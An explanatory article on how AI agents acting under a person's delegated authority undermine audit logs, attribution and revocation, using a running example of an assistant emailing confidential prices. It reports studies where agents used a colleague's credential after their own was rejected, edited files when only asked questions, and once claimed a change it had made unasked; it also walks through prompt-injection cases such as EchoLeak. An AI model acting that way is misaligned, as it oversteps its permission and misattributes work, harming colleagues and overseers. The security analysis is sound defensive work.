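# Repudiation and Persistent Delegated Actors as Security Risks of AI Agents

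## What is repudiation, and how does an AI agent come to hold a person's authority?

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out actions to complete a task that someone gave it. Agents read documents, query databases, send email and buy things, usually on the authority of a person or organisation called the principal. This creates two linked security problems. First, records may show an agent's action as the principal's, so the principal may be blamed for something the agent did, or may blame the agent for something they did themselves. Second, the agent may keep acting after the principal has changed or forgotten the original request. An agent that still holds authority and can still act at that point is a persistent delegated actor.

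This example shows both problems. On Monday at 9:00, Dana, an account manager, asks an AI agent to follow up with every customer whose renewal is due. The agent can read customer records and send email from Dana's account. Dana changes jobs on Wednesday. On Friday at 3:00, the agent emails confidential prices to a customer. The two problems are determining who is responsible for that email and why the agent could still send it.

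### Repudiation

Security engineers call the problem Dana's employer now has "repudiation", a term older than AI agents. *The threats to our products* (Kohnfelder and Garg, 1999) gave Microsoft's developers a checklist of six threats to look for while designing software. The initials spell STRIDE, and security reviews still use the list, now for agents as well. Microsoft's current documentation roughly defines the six threats this way. Spoofing is using someone else's identity, such as by logging in with a stolen password. Tampering is maliciously changing data, either in a database or in transit over a network. Repudiation is a user's denial of an action when nobody else can prove otherwise. Information disclosure exposes data to people who should not see it. Denial of service makes a system unavailable to its legitimate users. Elevation of privilege gives someone powers the system's owners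 never meant them to have.

Unlike the other five threats, which are failures inside the system, repudiation becomes a problem afterwards, when somebody asks who did what and the system's owner can't answer. Adam Shostack, who helped Microsoft's teams with this kind of analysis, published a chart in 2007 that pairs each threat with the property it violates. Repudiation violates non-repudiation, which means having evidence strong enough to defeat a false denial. The chart's first example of a denial is "I didn't send that email", the same denial Dana is about to make.

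Kohnfelder and Garg listed three things that repudiation threats have in common: a way to keep an important event out of the log, spoofing to hide who acted, and tampering with the log. Dana's case can arise without any of them. The email service may have logged the message correctly, the account was genuine, and nobody altered the records afterwards. The company still cannot tell whether Dana or the assistant sent the prices, because both act through the same account.

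Writers disagree about whether a denial has to be a lie to count as repudiation. The difference seldom matters much with ordinary software, but with agents it separates three situations.

In one, a person falsely blames the agent. Suppose Dana typed the prices into the email, or told the assistant to send them, and now says the assistant did it unprompted. This fits the description of repudiation in Microsoft's training page *Repudiation*, where someone takes an action and claims otherwise, with or without malicious intent. One of the page's examples is using another person's account to avoid getting caught. An agent is better cover than a colleague's account because it has a legitimate reason to send Dana's email.

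In another case, a person gets the blame for what the agent did. In the example as first told, the message carries Dana's name, and Dana truthfully denies sending it but cannot prove it. Shostack allows for this in a later book chapter, O'Reilly's *Repudiation and Proof*, where a claim of not being responsible "may or may not be true".

Sometimes nobody can tell which story is true, because the records fit both equally well. Dana may not be lying, since she may not remember whether Monday's conversation touched on prices. O'Reilly's *Threat Modeling Gameplay with EoP*, a book about a card game for finding threats, treats repudiation as the inability to prove that someone did something. It recommends keeping a record of what happened, who did it and when, in a form that nobody can alter later. In Dana's case, it is easy to establish what happened and when, but the records don't show who did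 it.

False blame and wrongful blame differ in what happened on Friday, but poor records can leave an investigator unable to tell which occurred. Because this can happen whether or not Dana is lying, a company cannot fix the problem by hiring honest people.

Official definitions of non-repudiation mostly address false denials. The *non-repudiation* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, collects about a dozen definitions. Several describe protection against an individual "falsely denying" an action. Some of these add the capability to determine whether a given individual took the action, which would establish Dana's innocence as readily as guilt. Other definitions concern digital signatures and require that an outsider be able to verify that data came from whoever possesses a certain private key. If Dana and the assistant can both use the key, the signature can't show which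 of them signed.

AU-10, a standard US security control, has the same gap in its wording. As reproduced on FedRAMP's *Audit and Accountability* page for cloud services that sell to the US government, it requires irrefutable evidence that an individual, or a "process acting on behalf of an individual", performed an action. Read literally, the control would be satisfied by evidence that either Dana or Dana's assistant sent the email. This was harmless when the process was a mail program, which sends what its user wrote when the user presses the button, but an agent writes the message and decides when to send it.

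### The agent, its harness and its tools

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for online identity, distinguishes agents from other software by how their actions are decided. Conventional programs follow rules developers wrote in advance, while an agent acts on decisions its model makes as it runs, which can differ from one run to the next.

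OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) illustrates the difference with an invoice-processing job, during which the company's subscription to a document-signing service is found to be about to lapse. A human employee sees that renewing it means a new contract, and refers the decision to a superior. Conventional software stops because a renewal falls outside its rules. An agent may infer that the renewal helps the task, and try to pay. The vendor and the amount may both be within the limits, so no individual check fails, and the company ends up with a commitment that nobody authorised.

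A language model only produces text. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its instructions, tools and credentials and runs the actions the model selects. A tool is a function the model can call, such as "look up a customer" or "send an email". South notes that tools are often wrappers around a service's existing programming interface, with a description attached so that a model can work out when to use them. OpenAI cautions that a harness does not by itself isolate the agent. What the agent can reach depends on the environment it runs in and the credentials it can use.

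On Monday at 9:00, Dana types a sentence. The harness passes it to the model along with descriptions of the two tools. The model's output calls for a search of the customer records, the harness runs the search and returns the results, and the model writes a message and calls the email tool. The harness then contacts the email service and presents a token, a digital credential that a program shows to a service to act there. The service checks the token, sends the message and adds a line to its audit log, which records who did what and when. Investigators will read this log later.

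The email service receives a token and a message to send, but not Dana's sentence. The token covers sending mail in general and isn't limited to renewals or to Monday. In OpenAI's terms, a valid credential opens a system without establishing which particular actions anyone authorised. The task exists only inside the harness, in ordinary language, which is imprecise. South contrasts such language with clicking a button or submitting a form, which leaves a clear, auditable sign of what the user wanted. With free text, the agent has to work out the extent of its own authority. A reasonable colleague could think that "follow up" includes quoting a price, or that "every customer whose renewal is due" includes one whose renewal falls due on Thursday, after Dana has changed jobs.

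### What the assistant receives, and for how long

The token was issued earlier, when Dana connected the assistant to the email account. Such connections usually use OAuth, a standard for giving one program limited access to a person's account on another service. Without OAuth, people gave outside programs their passwords, as *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) explains. The program had to store the password and could do nearly anything the account's owner could. The owner could end that access only by changing the password, which also cut off every other program that used it. OAuth instead gives each program its own credential.

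The standard names four roles. Dana is the resource owner, and the email service is the resource server. The assistant is the client, which is also how South classifies agents that use outside services. The authorization server, which the email provider typically runs, issues the tokens. A typical grant for a web application, following Hardt and Google's guide for developers, goes like this:

1. The harness sends Dana's browser to the authorization server with a list of scopes, which are codes for the kinds of access the assistant wants. One of them covers sending email.
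2. Dana signs in at that server and approves the request. This approval is called consent. Dana's password goes only to the authorization server, and the assistant never sees it.
3. The server sends the browser back to the assistant with an authorization code. The harness presents the code, together with proof that it is the client it says it is, and receives an access token. It often receives a refresh token too, though the standard leaves this to the server.
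4. To send a message, the harness calls the email service and attaches the access token. The service validates the token and carries out the request.
5. When the access token expires, the harness presents the refresh token to the authorization server and gets a new access token.

A similar grant would cover the customer records. In a company, Dana might not see a consent screen for each tool, because administrators can control an agent's access through a central policy. For agents that connect to consumer services such as personal email, South calls the consent flow the primary way to delegate authority.

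Dana takes part only in steps 1 and 2. *Access Token Lifetime*, an OAuth guide for developers, describes renewal as something an application does without the user's involvement. The guide also explains why there are two tokens. A service can check some access tokens from their contents alone, which is fast because it needs no database lookup but leaves no direct way to cancel a token early. The server therefore makes these tokens short-lived, so the client has to come back regularly for a new one and the server can refuse each time. The UK Ministry of Justice's *Token Lifetime Policy* keeps a one-hour default for a similar reason. With an eight-hour token, staff who discovered a theft could not cut off the session until the eight hours had run out.

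Refresh tokens last much longer, and the provider decides how long. Watson (2026) notes in *OAuth 2.0 Refresh Token and Authorization Expiration*, a draft that would let servers tell clients the expiration date, that OAuth 2.0 has no binding rule on when these tokens expire. Microsoft's default is 24 hours for applications that run entirely in a web page and 90 days for everything else. Each use of a Microsoft refresh token also returns a new one, so a client that keeps working may hold access well beyond the first 90 days.

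With these figures, the access token issued on Monday at 9:00 has expired by 10:00. On Friday the harness uses the refresh token, which has about 86 days left, to get a new access token, and then sends the prices. Every check succeeds without involving Dana.

### Delegation

In Watson's draft, a refresh token is a way to obtain access tokens within an existing permission, but it does not grant or renew that permission. The assistant kept going from Monday to Friday because the permission itself lasted.

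An AI agent comes to hold a person's authority through delegation, a grant of authority from a principal to an agent that can outlast any one session or request. In *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*, Mishra and Sharad (2026) define delegation as a durable authorisation context whose scope persists independently of any single run of the agent. One delegation can cover many runs, including retries and tasks with no visible connection to each other. An agent can also pass part of its authority to another agent, which is called re-delegation. Mishra and Sharad argue that ordinary logs record each action correctly but often cannot show which actions belonged to the same delegation.

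Dana therefore started several things on Monday that end at different times. The conversation ended when Dana closed the window. The access token expired an hour after the server issued it. The request has no clear end, because renewals keep coming due. The delegation ends when the permission expires or someone withdraws it early, which is called revocation. OpenAI warns that ending a task may not invalidate a token that another service already holds, so stopping the assistant would not have been enough to ensure that all access ended.

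In practice, various unrelated events cut off access. A 2021 forum thread, *Refresh Token for Project revoked after certain period*, quotes Google's list at the time: the user revokes access, the token goes unused for six months, the user changes a password and the token includes access to Gmail, or the account exceeds a limit on tokens. The list does not include finishing the task or changing jobs. According to Google's *Automatic OAuth 2.0 token revocation upon password change*, applications with access to a user's mail lose it after a password change until the user signs in again. If Dana's account was with Google, a routine password reset on Wednesday would therefore have blocked Friday's email, but it might not have affected the assistant's access to the customer records.

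## Why do an agent's actions look like its user's own?

The email service that receives Friday's message cannot determine who decided to send it. It identifies the sender from the credential that comes with the request, and the assistant's credential leads back to Dana. In the 2025 OpenID Foundation paper, South describes this as a general problem, with services often logging an agent's call "indistinguishably from an action taken directly by the user". South gives no figures for how often this happens, and it depends on which credential the agent uses.

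### A token issued on the user's behalf

Dana's assistant has its own token, so the provider can tell which application is calling and log it. Google's *Gmail log events*, a guide for administrators, lists fields for the name of the application that performed an action and its OAuth client ID, which identifies the application to Google. According to Google's *Updates to Gmail log events* (2025), when Google's own assistant, Gemini, reads a user's mail, the log shows "API" as the client type and Gemini as the application.

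*Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) therefore goes too far in claiming that an agent's action under a person's credential looks the same as the person's own "in every downstream log". With a token like Dana's, a careful investigator can find the assistant's name, but the name only shows which application made the request. The log line would be the same whether the assistant showed Dana a draft and waited for a click or wrote and sent the message with nobody watching.

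The investigator also has to know where to look. Google notes that administrators may need to add the application column to their search results. Microsoft's logs can be harder to read. Red Canary's *Entra ID service principals*, a security company's guide, reproduces a record of an application reading mail under its own permissions. The user field still contains a person's address, and the application appears only as a string of letters and digits.

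Both companies' logs identify human helpers better than AI agents. If Dana had let a colleague manage the mailbox, Gmail's log would list the colleague's address as the delegate. Microsoft's *Audit log detailed properties* lists separate codes for a mailbox's owner, an administrator and a delegate, but none for an AI agent.

Google has started to fill this gap. Gmail's log now has a field for whether an agent acted, but according to Google's *Workspace Studio log events*, the details are limited for now to "flows", which are automations built in Google's Workspace Studio. Google (2026) announced in August that flows would act under their own names by default, and that log entries for the emails they send would identify both the flow and its owner. The change covers only newly created flows, so an older one can still appear as its owner. None of this applies yet to assistants from other companies.

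### A browser where the user is already signed in

Some agents use websites directly, without a token. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome* describes a browser extension that reads pages, clicks, types and fills in forms on sites where the user is already signed in. A site recognises a signed-in browser by its session cookie, a piece of data that the browser sends with every request. The agent's requests carry the same cookie as Dana's and come from the same browser and internet address. Since no authorization server has issued anything to the agent, the site has no client ID to log. South points out that such agents bypass the authorization controls that services have built into their programming interfaces.

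If Dana's email account were with Google, the log entry for Friday's message might look like this under each arrangement. The field names are Google's and the values are made up.

| Field | Assistant uses its own token | Assistant uses Dana's browser |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Friday, 3:00 | Friday, 3:00 |
| Event | Send | Send |
| Owner | dana@example.com | dana@example.com |
| Subject | Your renewal | Your renewal |
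| Client type | API | Web |
| IP address | 203.0.113.20 (the assistant's server) | 198.51.100.7 (Dana's laptop) |
| Application name | Renewal Assistant | blank |
| OAuth client ID | client-4471 | blank |
| Delegate | blank | blank |
| By an agent | false | false |

Neither entry records Monday's request, the instruction the assistant was following on Friday, what the assistant had read beforehand, or whether Dana saw the text before it went out. The browser entry also shows no sign of the assistant, and Dana's own typing would have left the same line. If the field in the last row stays at "false" for agents that Google does not yet support, a manager could easily take it as proof that Dana sent the prices.

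A website can detect agents more reliably by closely monitoring how visitors behave. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) used a test site where seven browsing agents booked flights, shopped and posted in a forum, with 1,000 trials for each agent, and compared these with 546 sessions by 56 students. The browsers' technical characteristics were of limited use because several agents shared the same ones. Typing, scrolling and mouse movement distinguished the agents from the students and from each other. Some agents pasted text instead of typing it, or jumped to a button without moving the mouse across the page. A classifier trained on the data detected all seven agents, while commercial bot detection from the web security company Cloudflare detected one.

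This kind of data could help Dana only if the email provider had collected it on Friday and kept it with the log. The data would then show that software had operated the browser, but not whether Dana had told it to. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that agents may also come to move and type more like people, which is one reason some websites want agents to identify themselves.

### A developer's own credentials

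Coding agents often run on a developer's computer. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) describes how these agents install packages, schedule scripts and call outside services, all with the permissions of the person who runs them.

Cisco Duo's *Agentic AI security*, a page by a company that sells login security, describes a typical case. A developer wants an assistant to review proposed code changes and leave comments, so they give it the personal token they use on GitHub, a code-hosting service. The token also allows the assistant to merge code and delete repositories. GitHub receives the same token from the developer and the agent, usually from the same machine. The token identifies only the developer, whereas Dana's assistant had its own token, which identified the application.

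An agent's actions can also be recorded under the name of someone with no connection to the task. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) tested three recent models by continuing 100 real coding sessions in simulation, with another model writing the user's messages and the results of the agent's commands. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to submit a code change, the service rejects the agent's credential, and a colleague's working credential is in a nearby file. Each model used the colleague's credential in 1 to 6 of its 100 runs. Those rates probably understate the risk, because in some runs the agent never ran a command that would have revealed the credential.

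In one of these runs, DeepSeek V4 Pro switched to the account of a colleague, Victoria, submitted the change and switched back. The simulated user objected that this attributed the work to Victoria and asked whether the agent could withdraw the change. The agent withdrew it, using Victoria's account again. On a real service, the log would show that Victoria submitted and withdrew the change, although Victoria had neither done the work nor asked anyone to do it.

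### One account for many people's agents

Companies also create service accounts, which belong to software rather than a person, and let several people's agents share one. In Cisco Duo's example, 20 engineers share an account called "team-devops-bot" that controls the company's cloud systems. When the agent runs a command that destroys part of those systems, the cloud provider's log shows the bot's account. Investigators can tell that software ran the command, but not which engineer gave the order. If that engineer denies it, the other 19 have no way to clear themselves.

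### How many organisations can trace an agent's actions?

Strata, which sells identity software, reports that only 28% of organisations can trace agent actions "back to a human sponsor across all environments". The figure comes from *Securing Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a survey report that Strata commissioned from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. The Alliance's *The Visibility Gap in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) words the finding more loosely, reporting that 28% of respondents can reliably trace agent actions "to a human or system" in all environments. Another 46% can do so in some environments, 9% cannot do so at all and 16% are unsure.

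The difference matters for shared accounts. A company that can trace a deleted database only to "team-devops-bot" has identified a system, so it could truthfully count itself among the 28%. The share that can always name a person may well be smaller. Strata also reports that 44% of respondents use static API keys, which are fixed credentials that work until someone changes them, but the Alliance's figure covers those who "use or plan to use" them.

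According to its press release, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) surveyed 285 IT and security professionals online in September and October 2025. Strata paid for the project and helped write the questionnaire, and the Alliance's analysts interpreted the answers. The respondents described their own organisations, and an online questionnaire cannot test whether they could trace a real action.

A second survey found a similar pattern. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), which had 228 respondents, reports that 68% of organisations could not clearly tell agent activity from human activity, 43% used shared service accounts, and 31% let agents operate under human users' identities. Its sponsor, Aembit, sells access management for agents. Both surveys' sponsors benefit if the problem looks large, so the exact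 percentages deserve some caution, but shared accounts and identities are clearly common.

### Why ordinary detection helps little

Security teams also run software that looks for suspicious activity. The simplest kind looks for things an account should not be doing. It would find nothing on Friday, because Dana's account is allowed to send email and the assistant has permission to use it. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) makes the same point about agents in high-performance computing centres. An agent that an attacker has manipulated still has valid credentials and legitimate permissions, and its actions are broadly consistent with its role.

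Another approach is to learn what is normal for each account and flag departures from it, such as a new device, a new application or an hour the account almost never uses. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) calls this the only way to see an attack that uses legitimate tools and valid credentials. It might work on Friday, if Dana's account rarely sends anything at 3:00. The company would then get a useful alert that the account had behaved unusually, but Dana could have been working at an odd hour. The software also learns from everything the account does, so after a few weeks of follow-ups at 3:00, it would treat that hour as normal for Dana and stop flagging it.

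An agent can also do harm while passing every individual check, as in OpenAI's invoice example. Cisco Duo describes an agent that reads a database password, looks up customers' personal details and uploads a "backup" to online storage. The agent has permission for each step, but together the steps amount to data theft.

Canale and Soulis give a more general argument about detecting agents on a user's computer. They divide what an observer can see of a program *p* into its behaviour, β(*p*), and its identity, ι(*p*). Behaviour includes which other programs it starts and when it connects to the internet. Identity covers the names of the software and of the services it connects to. Suppose an agent *a* and an ordinary script *b* behave identically (β(*a*) = β(*b*)) and differ only in identity, because the agent connects to an AI service. Any detector *f* that uses only behaviour must give *f*(*a*)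 = *f*(*b*), so it either misses the agent or raises a false alarm about the script.

They tested this on one Windows workstation with 12 purpose-built agents and a set of ordinary programs, including "twins" that behaved exactly like an agent. Two simple behavioural rules wrongly flagged every twin. Their own detector, which also checks whether a program is connected to a known AI service, flagged none of the twins and found every agent in most runs. The test was small, and Canale and Soulis accept that finer features, such as the timing of an agent's commands, might separate agents from scripts without relying on names. Even a perfect detector of this kind would show Dana's employer only that an agent was running on the laptop, not whether Dana or the agent sent a particular email.

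### What prompt injection adds

Prompt injection means that someone other than Dana or the assistant could be responsible for Friday's email. A prompt injection is text in material an agent reads that the agent wrongly treats as an instruction. *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that it works because language models cannot reliably tell instructions they should trust from data they should not. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* describes a case close to Dana's, in which a user asks the agent to draft replies to email and one message contains a hidden instruction to forward the user's other emails to an attacker.

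Dana's assistant reads customer records, so it could come across an instruction in one. Suppose a customer writes on a support form that the confidential price list should go out with any renewal notice. The company's software copies the form into the customer's record. On Friday the assistant reads the record, follows the instruction and sends the prices. The log entry is the same as before, whichever arrangement the assistant uses.

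Identifying the account that sent an email no longer does much to establish who was behind it. The account is Dana's, and Dana authorised the assistant to send email. The assistant wrote and sent the message, but it was the customer who wanted the prices. The customer has no account with the company and appears in the log only as the recipient. Dana can truthfully deny sending the message, and the employer can truthfully reply that Dana's assistant sent it with Dana's permission.

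Security engineers call this a confused deputy problem, in which someone who lacks authority tricks a program that legitimately has it into using it for them. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes the untrusted text as borrowing the user's authority. Its authors argue that judging an agent's action requires knowing both who passed authority to whom and where the content that prompted the action came from. Gmail's log fields can show part of the chain of authority, namely that Dana's account and a certain application were involved. To find the customer, an investigator would need to trace the content, starting with what the assistant read before it wrote the email.

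Real products have had this weakness. Cisco Duo cites EchoLeak, a 2025 vulnerability in Microsoft's Copilot assistant that an attacker could exploit by sending the victim an email, even if the victim never opened it. Copilot read the email along with the company's trusted files and could put sensitive data into an outgoing web address, using only its legitimate access.

An agent can also do things its user didn't want without any attacker being involved. In another of Lim and Neo's scenarios, the user only asks questions, such as why some code is slow. The three models still edited files in 6 to 31 of 100 runs each, although some edits touched only comments or documentation. When a user asked how feasible a change was, one model replied that it had already made the change. Friday's email could have a similar cause, since Dana worded the request so loosely.

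Dana's instruction, the assistant's misreading and the customer's planted text would all leave the same line in the email provider's log. The evidence that could distinguish these causes is usually somewhere else. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) explains that when an agent causes harm on an outside service, the service sees the actions and the accounts, while the AI company holds the session logs that identify the run responsible. When an autonomous agent attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, Hugging Face stopped the attack and began to reconstruct what the agent had done. OpenAI separately noticed strange activity in the evaluation that had produced the attack. In Dana's case, the planted line is still in the customer's record unless somebody has edited it, but only the assistant's session logs could show that the assistant read the line before sending the prices.

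## Can logs show which actions belonged to which delegation?

Suppose Dana's employer obtains every record of Friday's email: the email provider's log, the customer database's log and the harness's list of tool calls. Suppose also that Dana gave the assistant a second job on Tuesday, to send the new price list to three resellers. Friday's email may have been a renewal follow-up that included too much, or a price-list mailing that went to the wrong address. The company needs to know which job the email belonged to so it can stop that job and check the other emails the assistant sent for it.

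Mishra and Sharad prove that ordinary logs cannot show which actions belonged to which delegation, even when no entries are missing. Their examples treat each task that a user hands over as a separate delegation, so one token can serve several delegations at once, as the assistant's token for Dana's mailbox does here.

### The proof

A log contains a set of events, *E*. Each event is one action, such as reading a document or sending a message. The log records each event's attributes, *attr*: who acted, what they did, to which file or account, when, and whether it worked. Tracing software may also record causal links between events, for instance that a call to a search tool set off a database query. These links form a set of pairs of events, *C* ⊆ *E* × *E*.

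Now let *D* be the set of delegations, and let *R* ⊆ *D* × *E* be the relation that assigns events to them. The pair (*d*, *e*) is in *R* if event *e* happened under delegation *d*. There is a fact of the matter about *R*, but ordinary logs have no field for it. Mishra and Sharad describe logging as a function *F* that keeps everything except the delegations:

*F*(*E*, *C*, *attr*, *D*, *R*) = (*E*, *C*, *attr*)

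Their proposition is that *R* is not identifiable. They prove this by constructing two different assignments that leave exactly the same logs, so no method can determine the true assignment from the logs.

1. Take any set *E* of at least two events, with any causal links and attributes, and two delegations, *d*₁ and *d*₂.
2. Choose two different subsets of the events, *S* and *S*′. Neither may be empty or contain every event.
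3. Let *R* assign the events in *S* to *d*₁ and all the others to *d*₂. Let *R*′ do the same with *S*′.
4. *R* and *R*′ differ, because *S* and *S*′ do. But *F* discards the assignment, so it returns (*E*, *C*, *attr*) in both cases.

There are 2ⁿ − 2 ways to assign *n* events to two delegations so that each delegation has at least one event, and all of them leave the same logs. These assignments form pairs that differ only by swapping the names *d*₁ and *d*₂. The swap still matters to Dana's employer because one name refers to the renewals and the other to the price list.

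The proof is short because it relies on a strong assumption, that the logs contain neither the delegation nor anything equivalent to it. A company could avoid this result by issuing a separate token for each delegation and using only services that log which token they received. The client ID in Gmail's log would not be enough to distinguish Dana's two jobs, because both use the same application.

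The proposition also allows for good guesses. If the assistant sent the three resellers their price lists on Tuesday afternoon and nothing else happened under that job, an investigator can be fairly confident that Friday's email was a renewal. Guessing gets harder when jobs overlap, and Mishra and Sharad measured how much harder in their experiments.

### Five log entries, two explanations

One of their examples is a log of five entries from two tools, a document editor and the chat service Slack. The same user and the same agent produced all five within a short time. The user could have made two requests, one for a summary to post in the sales channel and one for a written report. The last two columns below show two possible ways to assign the entries to these requests, but the log doesn't record either assignment.

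| Event | Log entry | Trace | Assignment 1 | Assignment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *e*₁ | Docs: read document D1 | T1 | Report | Summary |
| *e*₂ | Slack: search the sales channel | T2 | Summary | Summary |
| *e*₃ | Docs: read document D2 | T3 | Report | Report |
| *e*₄ | Slack: post "draft summary" in the sales channel | T4 | Summary | Summary |
| *e*₅ | Docs: write the report | T5 | Report | Report |

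The assignments differ only in why the agent read D1. If D1 is a confidential salary table, it matters whether the agent read it for a report that perhaps two people will see (assignment 1) or while preparing something it then posted to the whole sales channel (assignment 2). The log entries fit both explanations, though an investigator who can still open the post may be able to tell from its text which assignment the read belonged to.

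Investigators usually fall back on rules of thumb to group log entries into jobs, and Mishra and Sharad show that these rules give different results even for five entries. Grouping by time gives one job, because all the actions happened close together. Grouping by tool gives two, the document work and the Slack work. Grouping by trace gives five, because each entry has its own trace number.

### Why a trace or session number is not enough

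Tracing software gives a request a number and passes that number to every call the request sets off, so engineers can follow a failure back to its source. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, part of a widely used tracing standard, adds fields for agents, including the agent's ID, name and version and the ID of the conversation. These fields help with debugging, but a single trace number or conversation ID may not capture every action taken under a delegation, because one delegation can cover many traces and conversations.

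Retries can separate related actions in the log. When a call fails, the harness tries again later with a different tool, and the second attempt may begin a new trace. Parallel calls have a similar effect, because an agent that reads four files at once produces four events, none of which caused another. A sub-agent may also run in a different system with its own numbering. Session numbers fail in Dana's case because the assistant sent Friday's email in a later session than Monday's.

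Conversely, a single trace contains events under two delegations when an agent re-delegates part of its authority to a second agent and the tracing software connects the two. Anyone who used the trace number to identify the delegation would then wrongly treat the second agent's actions as covered by the first agent's wider authority.

Mishra and Sharad explain that authority and causation are separate relations. Two events share a cause when one led to the other or some earlier event led to both. They share authority when the same grant permitted them. A customer's planted instruction may have helped cause Friday's email, but it gave nobody permission to send it. Dana's delegation gave the assistant that permission, and it also covers Monday's emails to other customers, even though those emails did not cause Friday's.

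They measure the gap with Comp(*d*), the number of causally connected clusters of events that a delegation *d* is spread across. If Comp(*d*) is more than 1, a search that starts from one event and follows the causal links will miss part of the delegation.

This is also why better reconstruction of causes doesn't solve the problem. *AgentTrails* (2026) takes an agent's tool calls in order and works out which ones used the results of earlier ones. That could help to show that the assistant read the support form before it wrote the email. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) lets an auditor ask different questions about the same action, such as which policy led the agent to choose a tool and where a reservation number came from. Both approaches explain why an agent did something, but they don't establish which grant of authority it was using unless the material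 they start from already contains that.

Chains of agents make the loss worse. Surapani and colleagues describe a request that passes from a coordinating agent to a sub-agent, then to a retrieval agent and finally to the program that runs the tool. Each has a valid identity, yet the final record may have no connection to the task that a person authorised. The researchers call this the attribution gap. One reason is that agents in the middle may summarise or drop the original task before passing the work on, so even a complete set of their messages may not contain the task.

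### Recording the delegation when the action happens

Mishra and Sharad propose recording the delegation at the time rather than reconstructing it afterwards. They place a gateway, software that tool calls pass through, between the agent and its tools. The gateway can be a separate program that intercepts the agent's network traffic, a library inside the harness, or code in the services themselves.

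When a user delegates something, the gateway issues an identifier and ties it to the authenticated user, the time and the session. It attaches that identifier to every tool call made under the delegation. It also translates each tool's terms into a common vocabulary, so that "get" in one tool and "download" in another both become "read". The gateway doesn't need access to the prompts or file contents.

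Its entry for Friday's email might include these fields. The names are Mishra and Sharad's and the values are made up.

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| time | Friday, 3:00 |
| delegation_id | del-renewals |
| delegation_parent_id | blank |
| principal.user_id | dana |
| agent.agent_id | renewal-assistant |
| tool.name | email |
| action.semantic | share |
| action.tier2.direction | external |
| trace.trace_id | T91 |

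The company can now tell that the assistant sent the email under Monday's renewals request. A search for "del-renewals" would find everything else the assistant did for that request in any connected tool, including which customer records it read, even if the trace numbers differ.

The parent field records re-delegation. If the assistant asks a sub-agent to write the emails, the sub-agent can have its own delegation, with "del-renewals" as its parent. An investigator can then search the logs for every action under Monday's delegation and its descendants. The field is optional in the published format, but a company that leaves it out can't run this search and will lose track of sub-agents that work under their own identifiers.

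When a call reaches the gateway with no delegation attached, the gateway still logs it and marks the delegation as unknown rather than inferring one. *AID-Guard* (2026), a proposed system for authorising agents' actions, has a related rule that missing evidence makes a record incomplete, and that an auditor must never treat the gap as proof that nothing happened.

A simpler design would send the identifier along as a label. kube-agentic-networking's *0033 Observability*, a proposal for agents that run on the Kubernetes platform, sends labels for the delegating user and the agent using Baggage, a standard way to pass labels between programs. Both of Dana's jobs would carry the same two labels. A third label for the delegation would distinguish them, but Mishra and Sharad object that a compromised agent could write any label and attribute its actions to a harmless job. Their gateway therefore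 issues the identifiers itself and treats anything the agent supplies as an untrusted hint.

The data company Snowflake's access log, which is already in use, has a similar gap. According to Snowflake's *ACCESS_HISTORY view* (2026), the log gained a column in August that lists the agents behind each access, from the nearest agent to the one at the top. Most of the logs in the previous section offer less than this. But the column doesn't identify the delegation, so an agent doing two jobs for the same user would leave the same list for both. For agents from outside Snowflake, both the name and the ID are blank.

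The gateway relies on the harness to keep Dana's two jobs apart and send the right identifier with each tool call. It can't determine which job a call is for from the call itself, which contains little more than the log does. Mishra and Sharad's consistency check would flag an identifier that appeared under two different users, but not an assistant that mixed up two of Dana's own delegations within one session. The scheme therefore seems safest when each delegation has its own session.

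### How badly do the usual methods do?

Mishra and Sharad tested how well investigators could match actions to delegations without the gateway. Most of the data came from a simulation with 10,000 users, 100,000 agents and a million files. Each delegation produced between 20 and 500 events, and between 10% and 40% of users had at least two delegations open at once. Depending on the tool, 60% to 80% of events carried a trace number.

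The simulations covered three kinds of work, with 3,000 runs of each. In W1, an agent reads from several tools in parallel and combines the results. In W2, agents start other agents and pass authority to them. In W3, an agent repeatedly tries an approach, fails, backtracks and tries another.

They compared three methods of sorting the events into delegations:

- B0 groups events with the same trace number. Where that is missing, it uses a session or task number, or leaves the event by itself.
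- B1 groups events that happen close together, within 5 seconds, 30 seconds or 2 minutes. The results are for whichever window did best on each kind of work.
- B2 starts with traces and sessions, then merges groups that are close in time and have the same user, agent and tool. Mishra and Sharad consider it the closest to what security teams do now.

The two most important measures are recall, the share of a delegation's events that the method finds, and ambiguity, the number of different groupings that fit the evidence. An ambiguity of 1 is best. The table gives medians, with 5th-percentile recall in brackets. One delegation in twenty had recall that low or lower.

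| Work | B0 ambiguity | B0 recall | B1 ambiguity | B1 recall | B2 ambiguity | B2 recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W1 | 1 | 0.06 (0.03) | 169 | 1 (0.79) | 1,543 | 1 (1) |
| W2 | 1 | 1 (0.50) | 10,856 | 1 (1) | 107,718 | 1 (1) |
| W3 | 1 | 0.04 (0.03) | 130 | 1 (0.68) | 1,107 | 1 (1) |

B0 and B2 fail in different ways on W1 and W3. B0 gives a single answer that leaves out about 95% of the delegation, because a trace covers only one causally connected cluster of events and the median delegation was spread across 35 separate clusters in W1 and 55 in W3. B2 finds every event but leaves more than a thousand possible groupings.

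If Dana's employer used B0, it might find Friday's email but miss most of the others the assistant sent under the same request. With B2, it would have all of these emails but no reliable way to separate them from emails for other jobs.

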